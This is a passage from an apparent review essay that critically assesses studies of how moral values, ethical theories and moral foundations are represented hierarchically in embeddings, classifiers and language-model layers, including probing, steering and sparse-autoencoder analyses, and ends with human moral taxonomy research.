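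| Moral Foundations Theory | 2 | Loyalty/betrayal → patriotism |
| Ross's duties | 1 | Fidelity |
| Human rights | 3 | First generation → political rights → right to vote |

The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties, such as keeping promises, repairing harm and not injuring others. Each duty holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. The rights follow the jurist Karel Vasak's three generations: civil and political rights, then economic, social and cultural rights, then collective rights such as peace and self-determination. The moral foundations are not grouped at a higher level into individualizing and binding ones, so nothing in the training favours that division.

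Seven language models place each text in a hierarchy by voting, one level at a time. A category wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and people settle the cases that remain. In the researchers' example, "Stealing bread to save a starving child" is classified under benevolence and then under caring. The models also vote on whether the text supports or opposes the value. Each vote limits the choices in the next, so a mistake at the top has the same effect as in hard gating, but here it enters the training labels.

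The training loss applies the contrastive penalty once per level and averages the results:

$$L_{\text{hier}}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}L_v$$

In $L_v$, two texts match if their labels agree on the first $v$ levels and they take the same side, for or against. Suppose the reference text supports caring, and the batch contains four other supporting texts. At the first level, three of them match, so each receives a third of the pull towards the reference. At the second level, two match and each receives half. At the third level, only one matches, and it receives all of the pull.

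| Other text | Levels shared | Share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 3 | 0.61 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 2 | 0.28 |
| Universalism–nature | 1 | 0.11 |
| Power–dominance | 0 | 0 |

Minimising this loss should produce clusters within clusters. But the method needs a tree, and Schwartz's values do not form one. Kim and colleagues put humility under both self-transcendence and conservation. If one humility text is voted into self-transcendence and another into conservation, their labels differ at the top level, and the loss treats them as unrelated. Training also pushes apart Dana's two values, rule-following and dependability, because they are on different branches.

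A second stage of training connects the four theories. Kim and colleagues grouped all the texts by general similarity, asked a language model to summarise each group in a sentence, and kept 274 of these sentences as anchors. Training then pulls each text towards its anchor and away from the others. Their example is "Helping others", which links benevolence in Schwartz's theory, care in Moral Foundations Theory, Ross's duty of beneficence and a right to aid.

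Some anchors describe a type of event more than a value. One group, summarised as "Sacrificing someone to save others", contained "Sacrificing my life to save children from a burning church" and "Sacrificing teammates to win the game". The first is heroic and the second is closer to betrayal. Pulling both towards one anchor works against the first stage of training, which separates texts by value and by whether they support that value.

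### What the tests of HiVES measure

Kim and colleagues compare HiVES with the general-purpose encoder they started from and with UniVaR, an earlier embedding space for values. The first test checks whether texts closer in the hierarchy have higher cosine similarities, and HiVES beats both alternatives by more than 20 per cent. The second test measures the correlation between cosine similarity and a target score, which is one point for every level two texts share, plus half a point if they take the same side. On this test, the gain is over 50 per cent.

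Both tests measure what the training loss was designed to produce, so a large gain over encoders that had never used these hierarchies is expected. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of texts held back for testing. The results show that a network can learn a hierarchy of this size, but they are much weaker evidence that the hierarchy was a good one, since a network trained on an arbitrary tree might improve just as much when scored against that tree. Training on an arbitrary tree for comparison, as Yeste and Rosso did with a randomly ordered circle of values, would be a useful check.

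The third test conflicts with the other two. It assigns each value a direction, from the texts that oppose it to the texts that support it, and gives a higher score the closer these directions are to right angles with each other. HiVES does better on this test too, which the researchers take as a sign that it keeps values distinct. But with a perfect score, benevolence would be no closer to universalism than to power, and the directions would contain no hierarchy. Most of the HiVES directions are close to right angles, but some related values, such as fairness, justice and reciprocity, form small groups.

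Practical uses provide more independent evidence, and the results are modest. The researchers used HiVES to help build value profiles of demographic groups from a small part of a set of opinion surveys, then asked language models to predict each group's most likely answer to other questions. Adding the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent for one model, from 51.2 to 55.7 for another and from 56.8 to 59.1 for a third. The improvement is partly due to a separate database that rates how strongly texts express each value. Feeding HiVES embeddings into a language model to steer its answers had a weak effect.

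They also used prompts, instead of the embedding space, to test whether broad values are equivalent to their components combined. They told language models to support or reject either benevolence itself or its two components, caring and dependability. On a scale from −10 to 10, the answers averaged 6.5 when the models were told to support benevolence and 6.7 when told to support its components. The averages for rejection were −3.3 and −3.7. But when told to reject conformity, the models still scored 4.7 in its favour, compared with −1.7 when told to reject both of its components. For these models, conformity was apparently not equivalent to its two components, although the hierarchy defines it that way.

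### Scores for three ethical theories

The hierarchies so far classify values, duties and rights. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, use the normative theories of philosophy instead. Each case receives a score for consequentialism (α), virtue ethics (β) and deontology (γ), with

$$\alpha+\beta+\gamma=1.$$

A case with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 leans towards deontology. All possible combinations form a triangle whose corners are the pure theories. Beneath the three theories are fifteen sub-theories, which the classifier has to predict:

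| Theory | Sub-theories |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Act, rule, preference and negative utilitarianism; ethical egoism |
| Virtue ethics | Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic; ethics of care |
| Deontology | Kantian; Ross's duties; divine command; contractualism; rights-based |

The researchers collected 450 cases, 30 for each sub-theory, mostly from a dataset of personal stories posted on internet forums. Where they could not find enough, they gave the language model DeepSeek an explanation of the sub-theory and some examples, and had it write more. They also used DeepSeek V3 to produce the three theory scores, which they treated as the true values. They chose it because it agreed with human annotators more often than the alternatives did.

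The classifier combines three kinds of input. The first is the theory scores, together with simple measures of how evenly they are spread. The second is a list of 1,920 numbers made by joining the outputs of three sentence encoders. The third is a set of contextual features, such as the severity and duration of the consequences, the agent's intention, and the principles the act upheld or violated.

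A stacked classifier then makes the prediction in two steps. First, three classifiers each estimate the probability of every sub-theory. Two combine many decision trees, and the third separates the classes with linear boundaries. A fourth classifier then combines their estimates, learning how much weight to give each. The theory scores influence the prediction without ruling out any sub-theory, so the broad level constrains the result less than it would under hard gating.

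Given all its inputs, the classifier chose the right sub-theory in 88.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. The researchers then removed inputs to see what each contributed.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Equivalent out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, context and theory scores | 88.9% | 80 |
| Embeddings and context | 85.6% | 77 |
| Embeddings and theory scores | 81.1% | 73 |
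| Embeddings only | 77.8% | 70 |

### A gain of three cases

Aijaz and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/90, which a test set of 90 cases, a fifth of the total, would explain. If so, adding the theory scores gave the classifier three more correct answers, with or without the contextual features. Even if the scores corrected three errors and caused none, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The main result is also uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 81 to 94 per cent. It may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose this design after trying others and do not mention using a separate set of cases to choose it.

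Perhaps the theory scores help so little because most of the classifier's confusions were between sub-theories of the same theory, such as Aristotelian, Stoic and Confucian virtue ethics. Knowing that a case belongs to virtue ethics doesn't help the classifier tell these three apart.

The contextual features added seven correct answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. But some of these features are close to the labels, because the researchers group the principles upheld and violated under deontology, the features of consequences under consequentialism and the agent's intention under virtue ethics. If whoever filled in the features already knew the intended sub-theory, they could have passed it on to the classifier. The cases DeepSeek wrote to fit a named sub-theory could also reveal the label, since they are likely to use that theory's typical words. That would make them easier for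 DeepSeek to score.

The high accuracy of the embeddings alone supports the same conclusion. Philosophy students find it difficult to tell rule utilitarianism from contractualism, yet a classifier using embeddings from general sentence encoders got 70 of 90 answers right after training on at most 360 cases. Divine command theory was one of two sub-theories that the classifier never confused with another, which would be unsurprising if most divine command cases mention God.

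Aijaz and colleagues also treat the classifier's uncertainty as a measure of moral ambiguity. They use entropy, which is zero when one sub-theory has all the probability and highest when all fifteen are equally likely:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Rescaling the classifier's probabilities after training reduced average entropy from 1.66 to 0.61. The paper calls this a reduction of a third, but it is 63 per cent. The rescaling, with a temperature of 0.6, raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and divides the results by their sum. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. The order stays the same, so the classifier's answers do not change. A lower temperature would have reduced the entropy further.

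It is also unclear whether high entropy indicates a morally ambiguous case. The classifier was right in 89 per cent of cases but gave its first choice a probability above 70 per cent in only about 15 per cent, so much of its uncertainty was misplaced. A classifier with few examples can be uncertain about a text because the wording is unusual, even if every reader would recognise the argument.

### Does a case belong to an ethical theory?

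A philosopher could object to the labels. Consequentialism and its rivals, such as deontology, each imply a verdict on every act, so "an act-utilitarian case" cannot mean a case that only act utilitarianism applies to.

The label makes more sense as a description of the reasons given in a text. Dana might defend the same report by appealing to outcomes (the shop would have closed if the thefts had continued), to duty (she had promised her employer to be honest), or to character (a decent person could not have kept quiet). Aijaz and colleagues similarly describe their aim as predicting which theories best explain a decision and the reasoning expressed in the text.

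On this reading, the classifier may learn the vocabulary of justification but miss its structure. For example, "If everyone took money from the till, no shop could trust its staff" mentions consequences, but it could be a Kantian argument about a principle that would defeat itself if everyone followed it. A rule utilitarian could use the same words. Researchers could test for this problem with two sets of matched texts. The first set would give three different justifications for one act, and the second would express one justification in several vocabularies. A classifier that recognised the structure of a justification would give different answers within the first set and the same answer throughout the second.

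Aijaz and colleagues give a pluralist answer to the objection. They agree that a single act can fall under several theories. In their example, someone might withhold information to minimise harm, to uphold an institution's rules or to protect a vulnerable person. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" would hide these differences, while a set of scores can show that several perspectives apply at once. The scores are meant to describe overlapping ways of justifying an act, so it is not a problem that the theories all judge the same cases.

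This is a reasonable defence of the scores, but it does not fit how the researchers tested the classifier. Each of the 450 cases has one correct sub-theory, and accuracy counts every other answer as an error. If withholding information has three good justifications, the classifier should not lose a point for naming any of them. A better test would ask several people which justifications they see in each text and compare the spread of their answers with the classifier's probabilities.

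Requiring the scores to sum to one also causes a problem, because each score then shows only a theory's share of the total. Three equal scores could mean that every theory strongly supports the act, that the theories flatly disagree about it, or that the text gives hardly any reasons. The right–wrong line had the opposite fault, since it recorded the verdict without the reasons. Scoring each theory independently, with positive scores for approval and negative scores for disapproval, would record both.

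Mixing theories also differs from Ross's pluralism. Each theory is meant to be a complete account of what makes an act right, so a utilitarian would not say that utilitarianism explains 40 per cent of it. Ross's pluralism is about duties, several of which can bear on the same act with different strengths. Dana, for example, has a duty of fidelity to her friend and perhaps another to her employer. Duties are therefore easier than whole theories to treat as features of a case, much like the contributory reasons in Guarini's network. *VALUEFLOW* labels each of Ross's seven duties separately, whereas Aijaz and colleagues treat his entire theory as one of fifteen alternatives.

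## What layers and internal features encode

Most of the moral spaces described so far came from a network's final output, but a language model also produces activations at every layer. In one well-studied model, moral meaning that depends on context is easiest to read from layers near the middle. This partly supports the idea that early layers encode the word "stealing", middle layers encode unfairness, and late layers encode that something is morally wrong. But the evidence does not show that layers progress steadily from specific values to broad categories.

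### What a probe can show

High probe accuracy means the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose moral texts produce the activation (2, 1) and neutral texts produce (2, −1). A probe that reads the second number will always be right. But if every unit in the next layer gives that number a weight of zero, the number cannot affect the model's answer.

A probe may also detect something simpler than the concept it is named after. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In a fully trained model with 16 layers, accuracy was already 94 to 97 per cent in the first four layers. But a program that only checked which words occurred scored 86 per cent. The early layers may therefore encode little more than moral vocabulary.

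A second set of 200 pairs made vocabulary less useful. Both sentences in a pair describe the same action, but a word or two changes its moral status. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of pair, such as those that differ in motive, and tested it on a fourth kind that shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probe was right 85 per cent of the time and the word-checking program 60 per cent.

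That program was a weak comparison because it treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, whereas a network's embeddings tend to place pleasant words near each other. A general distinction between good and bad could explain some of the probe's success, but probably not all of it. One kind of pair contrasts giving bread to a "hungry" stranger with giving it to a "wealthy" one, so the more pleasant word goes with the less admirable act. Accuracy was at least 80 per cent whichever kind of pair was held back.

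The context-dependent pairs were easiest to decode at layers 8 to 10 during early training and at layer 7 in the finished model. (Researchers usually number layers from 0, so layer 7 is the eighth.) This is good evidence that the middle layers combine words into a moral meaning, but it isn't evidence of growing abstraction, because "lying to humiliate someone" is a more specific concept than "lying".

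Broad labels also do not appear at a different depth from specific ones. In the August 2026 study of how foundations group, Reblitz-Richardson detected each of six foundations from the first layer, as the earlier probe had detected moral content in general. But each foundation's probe compared that foundation with neutral text, so the loyalty probe could succeed without distinguishing loyalty from care.

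### Decodable, but how securely?

Two models can give the same probe accuracy but differ greatly internally. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the 16-layer model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which every layer has 64 small subnetworks and each word passes through eight of them. Probes reached 99 per cent accuracy on both. When random noise was added to the activations, probes on the mixture-of-experts model failed at about a quarter of the noise level that made probes on the first model fail. The combined output of the mixture-of-experts model's subnetworks was on average 74 times smaller than the corresponding output in the first model, so the same noise did more damage. Moral content was spread across nearly all the subnetworks. Of 1,024 probes, one for each subnetwork at each layer, 1,020 scored above 75 per cent.

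Differences in scale also complicate comparisons of how securely different layers represent morality. In the ordinary model, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times larger. When Reblitz-Richardson adjusted the noise to the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about two.

The most direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to change that information and see whether the output changes. Reblitz-Richardson tried this at each layer of a larger, 32-layer model. At the end of training, changes at layer 0 affected the output most, while the probe did best at layer 10. This may be because a change at layer 0 has 31 more layers in which to grow, which is a simpler explanation than the model storing moral information in the middle layers and using it early. Many layers also had almost perfect probe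 accuracy, so the choice of layer 10 is nearly arbitrary. Reblitz-Richardson presents the result only as an exploratory observation, without the necessary controls.

### Two layers and a car

A very small network is easier to examine completely. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on the Moral Machine data, a large online collection of people's decisions about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. For each side of the dilemma, the network receives counts of 23 character types, such as doctor, criminal or cat, rather than text.

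The network agreed with people's choices in 77 per cent of held-out dilemmas. This figure is hard to judge because the paper gives no score for always choosing the same side. In one of its later tests, that strategy would have been right 77.7 per cent of the time, though the labels there came from the model's own scores. The network had still learned something about the characters, since adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the probability of sparing it by 0.12 and adding a criminal lowered it by 0.10.

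To find where these preferences arise, Goel and colleagues measured how much the attention weights in each layer varied between dilemmas and how closely they followed the network's preference for one kind of character, then multiplied the two figures. The preference for law-abiding people over criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mainly in the second. Preferences based on age and social role involved both layers.

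The explanation in *Learning hierarchical representations of moral judgements from text* is that the network can recognise a criminal from a single character but must combine several to distinguish humans from animals. The input doesn't support this, because "cat" is a single character type just as "criminal" is. Attention may also correlate with a preference without causing it. Even if one layer encoded legality and another encoded species, they would not form a hierarchy, because legality is not a narrower version of species.

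The same study shows that being able to decode information from units does not mean the network depends heavily on them. Goel and colleagues searched the second layer for units that encoded the network's overall score for a dilemma, meaning which side it favoured after weighing all the characters. A simple classifier could read the favoured side from 45 of the 256 units with 95 per cent accuracy. Switching these units off reduced the network's agreement with the scores by only 1.2 percentage points, from 92.1 per cent. Switching off 45 random units had almost no effect, so the selected units did contribute, but the network either relied mostly on other units or had the same information elsewhere.

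### Locating the Knobe effect

The Knobe effect is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even though the person knowingly caused it without caring about it in both cases. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this effect in three language models. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was in 80 scenarios, half of which had harmful side effects.

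Each model was tested before and after finetuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects.

| Model | Before finetuning | After finetuning | After replacing activations at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
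| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap was 3.15 for 22 people who had rated some of the same scenarios in an earlier study. Finetuning clearly strengthened the effect in all three models. It also made average activations differ between harmful and beneficial scenarios, especially in the middle and later layers. Activations tend to grow with depth, so their larger size may explain some of that pattern.

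The last column reports a causal test. Raimondi and colleagues ran the same scenario through the original and finetuned versions of a model, then replaced the finetuned version's activations at one layer with the original's. At the best layer, this removed the bias entirely. They conclude that finetuning places the bias in a small set of layers.

That conclusion is too strong. Each later layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so replacing the activations at layer 15 also removes everything that finetuning changed in layers 0 to 14. The result is a hybrid of the original model up to layer 15 and the finetuned model after it. The test shows that the finetuned upper layers do not produce the effect by themselves, but it doesn't show that any single layer contains it. The cause could be spread over all the finetuned layers that the hybrid left out.

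The hybrids kept most of their general ability, losing between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points on average over four standard tests. Some losses on individual tests were larger, such as Mistral's drop of almost 10 points on a test of truthfulness.

### Foundation directions in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues combine decoding with intervention on a larger scale, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are much more capable.

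The researchers started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios, each violating one moral foundation, and used a language model to expand it to about 200 per foundation. In a check with 39 people, the new scenarios seemed about as wrong as the originals. A further category, social norms, contains behaviour that breaks a convention without being immoral. At every layer, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for one category from the average for another and scaled the difference to length 1. They could then score any text by how far its activation $h$ lies along this direction $v$:

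$$v=\frac{\bar h_A-\bar h_B}{\|\bar h_A-\bar h_B\|},\qquad s=v\cdot h$$

If the two averages differ by (3, 4), for example, the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new text at (4, 5) scores 6.4, and one at (2, 3) scores 3.6.

Social norms are a sensible contrast because both sets of scenarios describe people behaving badly in some way, in sentences of the same form. But the resulting direction mixes two levels of the hierarchy, because it contains both whatever distinguishes care from other foundations and whatever distinguishes moral violations from merely odd behaviour.

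### How well the directions separate real comments

To test the directions on ordinary language, Yu and colleagues applied them to the Reddit comments labelled by Trager and colleagues, keeping only comments with one confident label. For each foundation they compared the scores of labelled comments with those of a comparison group, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group. They divide it by the typical spread within the groups:

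$$\widetilde W=\frac{W(A,B)}{\sigma}$$

If every comment in the care group scored 0.4 spreads higher than its counterpart in the other group, the result would be 0.4. Dividing by the spread also removes the effect of activation size, which matters because activations are much larger in late layers.

Across the seven base models and five foundations, the distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the best separated foundation (median 0.39) and loyalty the worst (0.24). Yu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on text gives a model distinct directions for all five foundations before instruction tuning.

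The separation is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Another measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random comment from the labelled group scores higher than a random one from the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5. The lowest values were just above 0.55, and the medians were 0.56 for loyalty and 0.61 for authority. A direction with an AUC of 0.56 would misorder the two comments 44% of the time. Even the largest distance, 0.71, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

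These results also come from the best layer. For each model and foundation, the researchers discarded layers where the labelled comments scored lower than the comparison group, then reported the layer with the greatest separation. The smaller Llama model has 32 layers to choose from, so chance alone would produce some separation. Choosing the layer using half of the comments and measuring separation on the other half would remove this selection effect. Discarding layers also hides how unstable the directions were. In the base version of that model, the labelled comments scored lower than the comparison group in a third of the layers.

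Another problem is that the paper describes the comparison group in one place as comments without the foundation's label and elsewhere as non-moral or social-norm comments. If the group contained only non-moral comments, a high score for care could just mean that the direction responds to moral language of any kind.

The test was hard because the scenarios describe acts, while the Reddit labels record the concern a comment expresses. A comment defending loyalty to a friend may have little in common with a scenario about someone betraying a team, although both belong to the same foundation. Some transfer between such different texts is meaningful, even if the directions would make poor classifiers.

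### What post-training changes

After further training to follow instructions, the separation changed differently across model families. At the base model's best layer, it rose by 0.35 for care in the smaller Llama model and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. The larger Llama model hardly changed.

The increases are more convincing than the decreases. Yu and colleagues chose each layer because the base model did unusually well there, so the instruction-tuned version would tend to score lower even if training had changed nothing important. The Llama directions also became more consistent, a result that does not depend on choosing a layer. The share of layers with the order reversed fell from 33 to 4 per cent in the smaller model and from 25 to 3 per cent in the larger one.

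### Which foundations lie close together

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues compare the foundations with each other, which is a better test of the lower level of the hierarchy. For each pair, they again report the layer that separates the two most.

Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was the outlier in 12 of them. In the smaller instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, sanctity was 0.82 from authority, while loyalty was 0.07 from it. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Fairness, loyalty and authority therefore usually formed one group, with care and sanctity each separate. The division into individualizing and binding foundations would instead put fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority.

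Choosing the best layer can exaggerate a separation but cannot make one look smaller. Given the small distances between loyalty and authority, these models probably represent the two in much the same way, at least along the directions tested. This similarity also qualifies the claim of five distinct directions. Authority was the foundation most clearly separated from the comparison group, but it was barely separated from loyalty in the same models.

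Yu and colleagues suggest that training on text and later instruction tuning both reward compliance, which would draw fairness, loyalty and authority together. That could explain why the three are especially close in some instruction-tuned models, but it fits the base models less well, since they already show most of the pattern. The 14 models are also far from independent, since each base model has an instruction-tuned partner and models in one family share much of their training.

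### Splitting a foundation into features

A foundation direction is an average over many scenarios, so it may combine several narrower concepts. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and $b$ is a constant. On any given word, the strength $f_i$ is zero for most features. For the smaller instruction-tuned Llama model, the autoencoder has about 131,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and uses 64 of them for each word. With so many features, each one can specialise, ideally enough that a person can recognise what it responds to.

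Suppose physical suffering has the direction (1, 0) and emotional distress has the direction (0, 1). A text about a wound might have the activation (4, 0), and a text about an insult might have (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), so a care direction calculated from both would point halfway between the two features, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The care direction would represent a broad concept built from two narrower ones.

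Yu and colleagues looked for this structure in four models, using autoencoders trained by other researchers. At every fourth layer, they selected the ten features whose directions were most similar to each foundation's. They then ran 50,000 web documents through the models, collected the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. Five people checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8 per cent of them.

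The paper's main example is that care in the instruction-tuned Llama model divides into physical suffering and emotional distress. The evidence for the physical suffering part is good, since one feature at layer 23 responds to graphic accounts of suffering, such as rabbits being eaten alive by maggots. But the feature that the text gives for emotional distress appears under authority in the paper's list, with the description "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes", so one of the two entries must be a mistake.

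Other features make the general idea more plausible. In a Qwen2.5 model, separate features linked to care respond to condemnations of bullying, definitions of compassion, and medical accounts of injuries. One feature linked to authority responds to governments, and another to criminal justice. But some features are only loosely moral. A feature for low-calorie food counts as care, and one for job titles containing "assistant" counts as authority. GPT-5.1 did not confidently assign any feature to loyalty, which the researchers attribute to the limited sample of documents.

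The broader level of the hierarchy in this study came from the foundation directions, which the researchers used to select the features. The sparse autoencoder itself does not arrange its features in a tree. Saying that care "contains" a feature for bullying therefore means that the two directions are similar. A more demanding test would measure how much of the care direction the ten features reproduce together, and whether they reproduce it better than features chosen for another foundation.

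### Where the features peak

If moral concepts became more abstract with depth, the match between features and foundations might increase steadily from layer to layer. It did not do so in any of the four models:

| Model | Where features match foundations best |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | Layer 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Layer 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | High at layer 3, low from 7 to 15, highest at 23 |
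| Qwen3-30B, base | Low from layer 7 to 35, then a sharp rise at 39 |

The Llama models peak in the middle and the Qwen models towards the ends. One early feature in the Qwen2.5 model responds to mentions of government, which probably reflects vocabulary. Late features are not obviously more abstract. Several features at layer 39 of the Qwen3 model respond to the founding of institutions, which is about as concrete as the public-health warnings that activate a feature at layer 3.

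Post-training seems to change which foundations have the clearest features. These were fairness and loyalty in the base Llama model, and care and sanctity in the instruction-tuned version. Yu and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, but the two versions also had autoencoders from different projects, trained on different text and with different rules for choosing features, and either difference could change which features appear. The shift of the peak from layer 19 to layer 15 is uncertain for the same reason. It is also the smallest shift the study could have detected, because it sampled only every fourth layer.

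The layer where a concept shows up most clearly also depends on the measure. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, features matched foundations best at layer 15, but the foundation directions separated Reddit comments most clearly towards the end of the network. The first measure tests whether a concept lines up with a few clean features and the second tests whether it can distinguish two groups of real comments, so the same layer need not be best for both.

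### Steering the answers

Steering tests whether a direction can affect what a model does. Yu and colleagues added a multiple of a foundation direction to a model's activation at one layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and $\alpha=2$, the activation (2, 2) becomes (3.2, 3.6). A negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation the opposite way. To treat all models alike, the researchers set $\alpha$ between −0.2 and 0.2 times the typical activation length at that layer. If activations are typically 10 units long, the largest change is 2 units.

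The researchers measured the effect with a moral foundations questionnaire, on which people rate each item from 1 to 5. They scored each item by averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than having the model write an answer. A model that gave 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each would score 3.5. They then fitted a straight line to the scores at seven steering strengths.

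In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost linearly with steering strength. The effects were often small. The average slope for the smaller instruction-tuned Llama model was 1.42, so the strongest steering raised a score by about 0.28 on the five-point scale. The increase was about 0.52 for instruction-tuned Mistral, but only 0.03 for its base version. Post-training made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer and the Qwen models harder.

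The result of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that fitted a line well, so a success means that at least one layer behaved as predicted. The close fit is unsurprising, because almost any smooth response looks straight if the changes are small enough. It is more informative that the scores moved the right way, but even a random direction would achieve this at about half of the layers, and a search would usually find one of them. The paper does not report running random directions through the same search, which would show how much larger the real effects are.

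Yu and colleagues combined the ten sparse features closest to each foundation's direction into a single direction and steered with it. Across four models and five foundations, the combined direction did at least as well as the original in 17 of 20 cases. This suggests that the features include the parts of the original direction that matter for the questionnaire. The two tests are related, though, since the features were chosen for their similarity to that direction.

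Steering reduced general ability only slightly. Steering with whole directions lowered scores on a standard knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. Steering with features lowered them by up to 3.45 points in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so some of the features' stronger effect there may come with broader disruption to the model.

### What intervention adds, and what a questionnaire leaves open

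A probe might detect information that the model does not use. Steering shows that moving the activation along a direction changes the model's answers, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Removing information is a better test of ordinary use, and the results are less encouraging. Switching off the 45 units in the Moral Machine network had only a small effect. According to Reblitz-Richardson, suppressing a probe's direction also failed to capture a language model's behaviour, because the model had the same information in other places.

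Yu and colleagues scored each direction on the questionnaire items for its own foundation, so the main result does not show whether steering towards care raises only care or makes the model agree with moral statements in general. Steering could also make the model favour any statement that mentions compassion, without changing how it judges a case.

A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers steered the models along the direction from authority to care and scored them on a different questionnaire, based on Schwartz values. The theory predicts higher scores for values such as benevolence and lower ones for values such as conformity. The scores moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, which is better than chance, although some of the 84 are averages of others. The researchers also corrected for a tendency to agree with everything. Steering towards care should also have made answers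 to a question about political views more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of 14 models.

Yu and colleagues present their directions as evidence for several moral dimensions rather than a single dimension of harm. Settling that question requires a comparison with harm itself, which none of these experiments includes.

Steering a model on cases like Dana's would test the hierarchy more directly. Steering towards loyalty should make the model judge her report more harshly, with much less effect on its judgement of the theft. Steering with a feature for physical suffering should change its judgement of a punch more than its judgement of an insult, while the broader care direction should change both. If the narrow features and the broad direction had the same effects on every case, they would all represent the same concept, and there would be no hierarchy.

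## Moral categories found without a theory given in advance

The language models that Yu and colleagues examined did not divide the moral foundations into individualizing and binding ones. This counts against the models only if people divide them that way. Moral Foundations Theory doesn't establish whether they do, because people could share all the foundations and still group them differently. Several researchers have therefore tried to derive the categories from people's judgements or writing.

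### Predicting one wrong from another

Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, borrowed a method from research on how people think about animals. People who learn that robins have a hidden biological property think sparrows are more likely than geese to have it, because they see robins and sparrows as more similar kinds. Researchers can use the strength of these guesses to reconstruct a tree of categories that nobody has stated.

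Landy and Bartels described something a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do something else. For example, how likely is someone who pushes ahead in a long queue to drive past an injured man on an empty road? Each of 372 participants made 64 such judgements on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The acts were seven violations of each of six foundations, seven harmless acts such as parasailing, and seven minor breaches such as bumping into someone without saying "excuse me". The violations were about equally wrong on average, so participants could not simply group the worst acts together.

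The relatedness of two categories is the average of the judgements in both directions. If queue-jumping makes the neglect 70 per cent likely and the neglect makes queue-jumping 50 per cent likely, the score is 60. These are the averages:

| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Liberty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60 | 52 | 56 | 52 | 45 | 37 |
| Fairness | | 63 | 57 | 55 | 46 | 35 |
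| Authority | | | 68 | 55 | 40 | 38 |
| Loyalty | | | | 61 | 39 | 35 |
| Liberty | | | | | 60 | 28 |
| Purity | | | | | | 36 |

Care is closer to authority than to fairness, which does not fit the individualizing–binding division. A clustering procedure produced a tree with three branches. One large branch joined care, fairness, authority, loyalty and the breaches of etiquette. The other two, liberty and purity (sanctity), lay far from that branch and from each other. Landy and Bartels tentatively call the large branch "propriety", because its rules are mostly explicit, learned early and about social behaviour.

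Purity is an odd branch because its score with itself (36) is no higher than its scores with care (37) and authority (38). Participants did not think that someone who had broken one purity rule was especially likely to break another. This may be because many purity violations are so unusual that they seem unlikely whatever the person has done before.

### How much of the tree is rarity?

Landy and Bartels tested their tree against one with the two branches of Moral Foundations Theory. When participants chose which of two people was more likely to commit a given violation, 61 per cent of their answers fitted the new tree. When they chose which of two violations a given person was more likely to commit, 74 per cent of their answers fitted it. The second result is biased towards the new tree because the answer that would support the older theory was always a purity or liberty violation, which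 people consider rarer.

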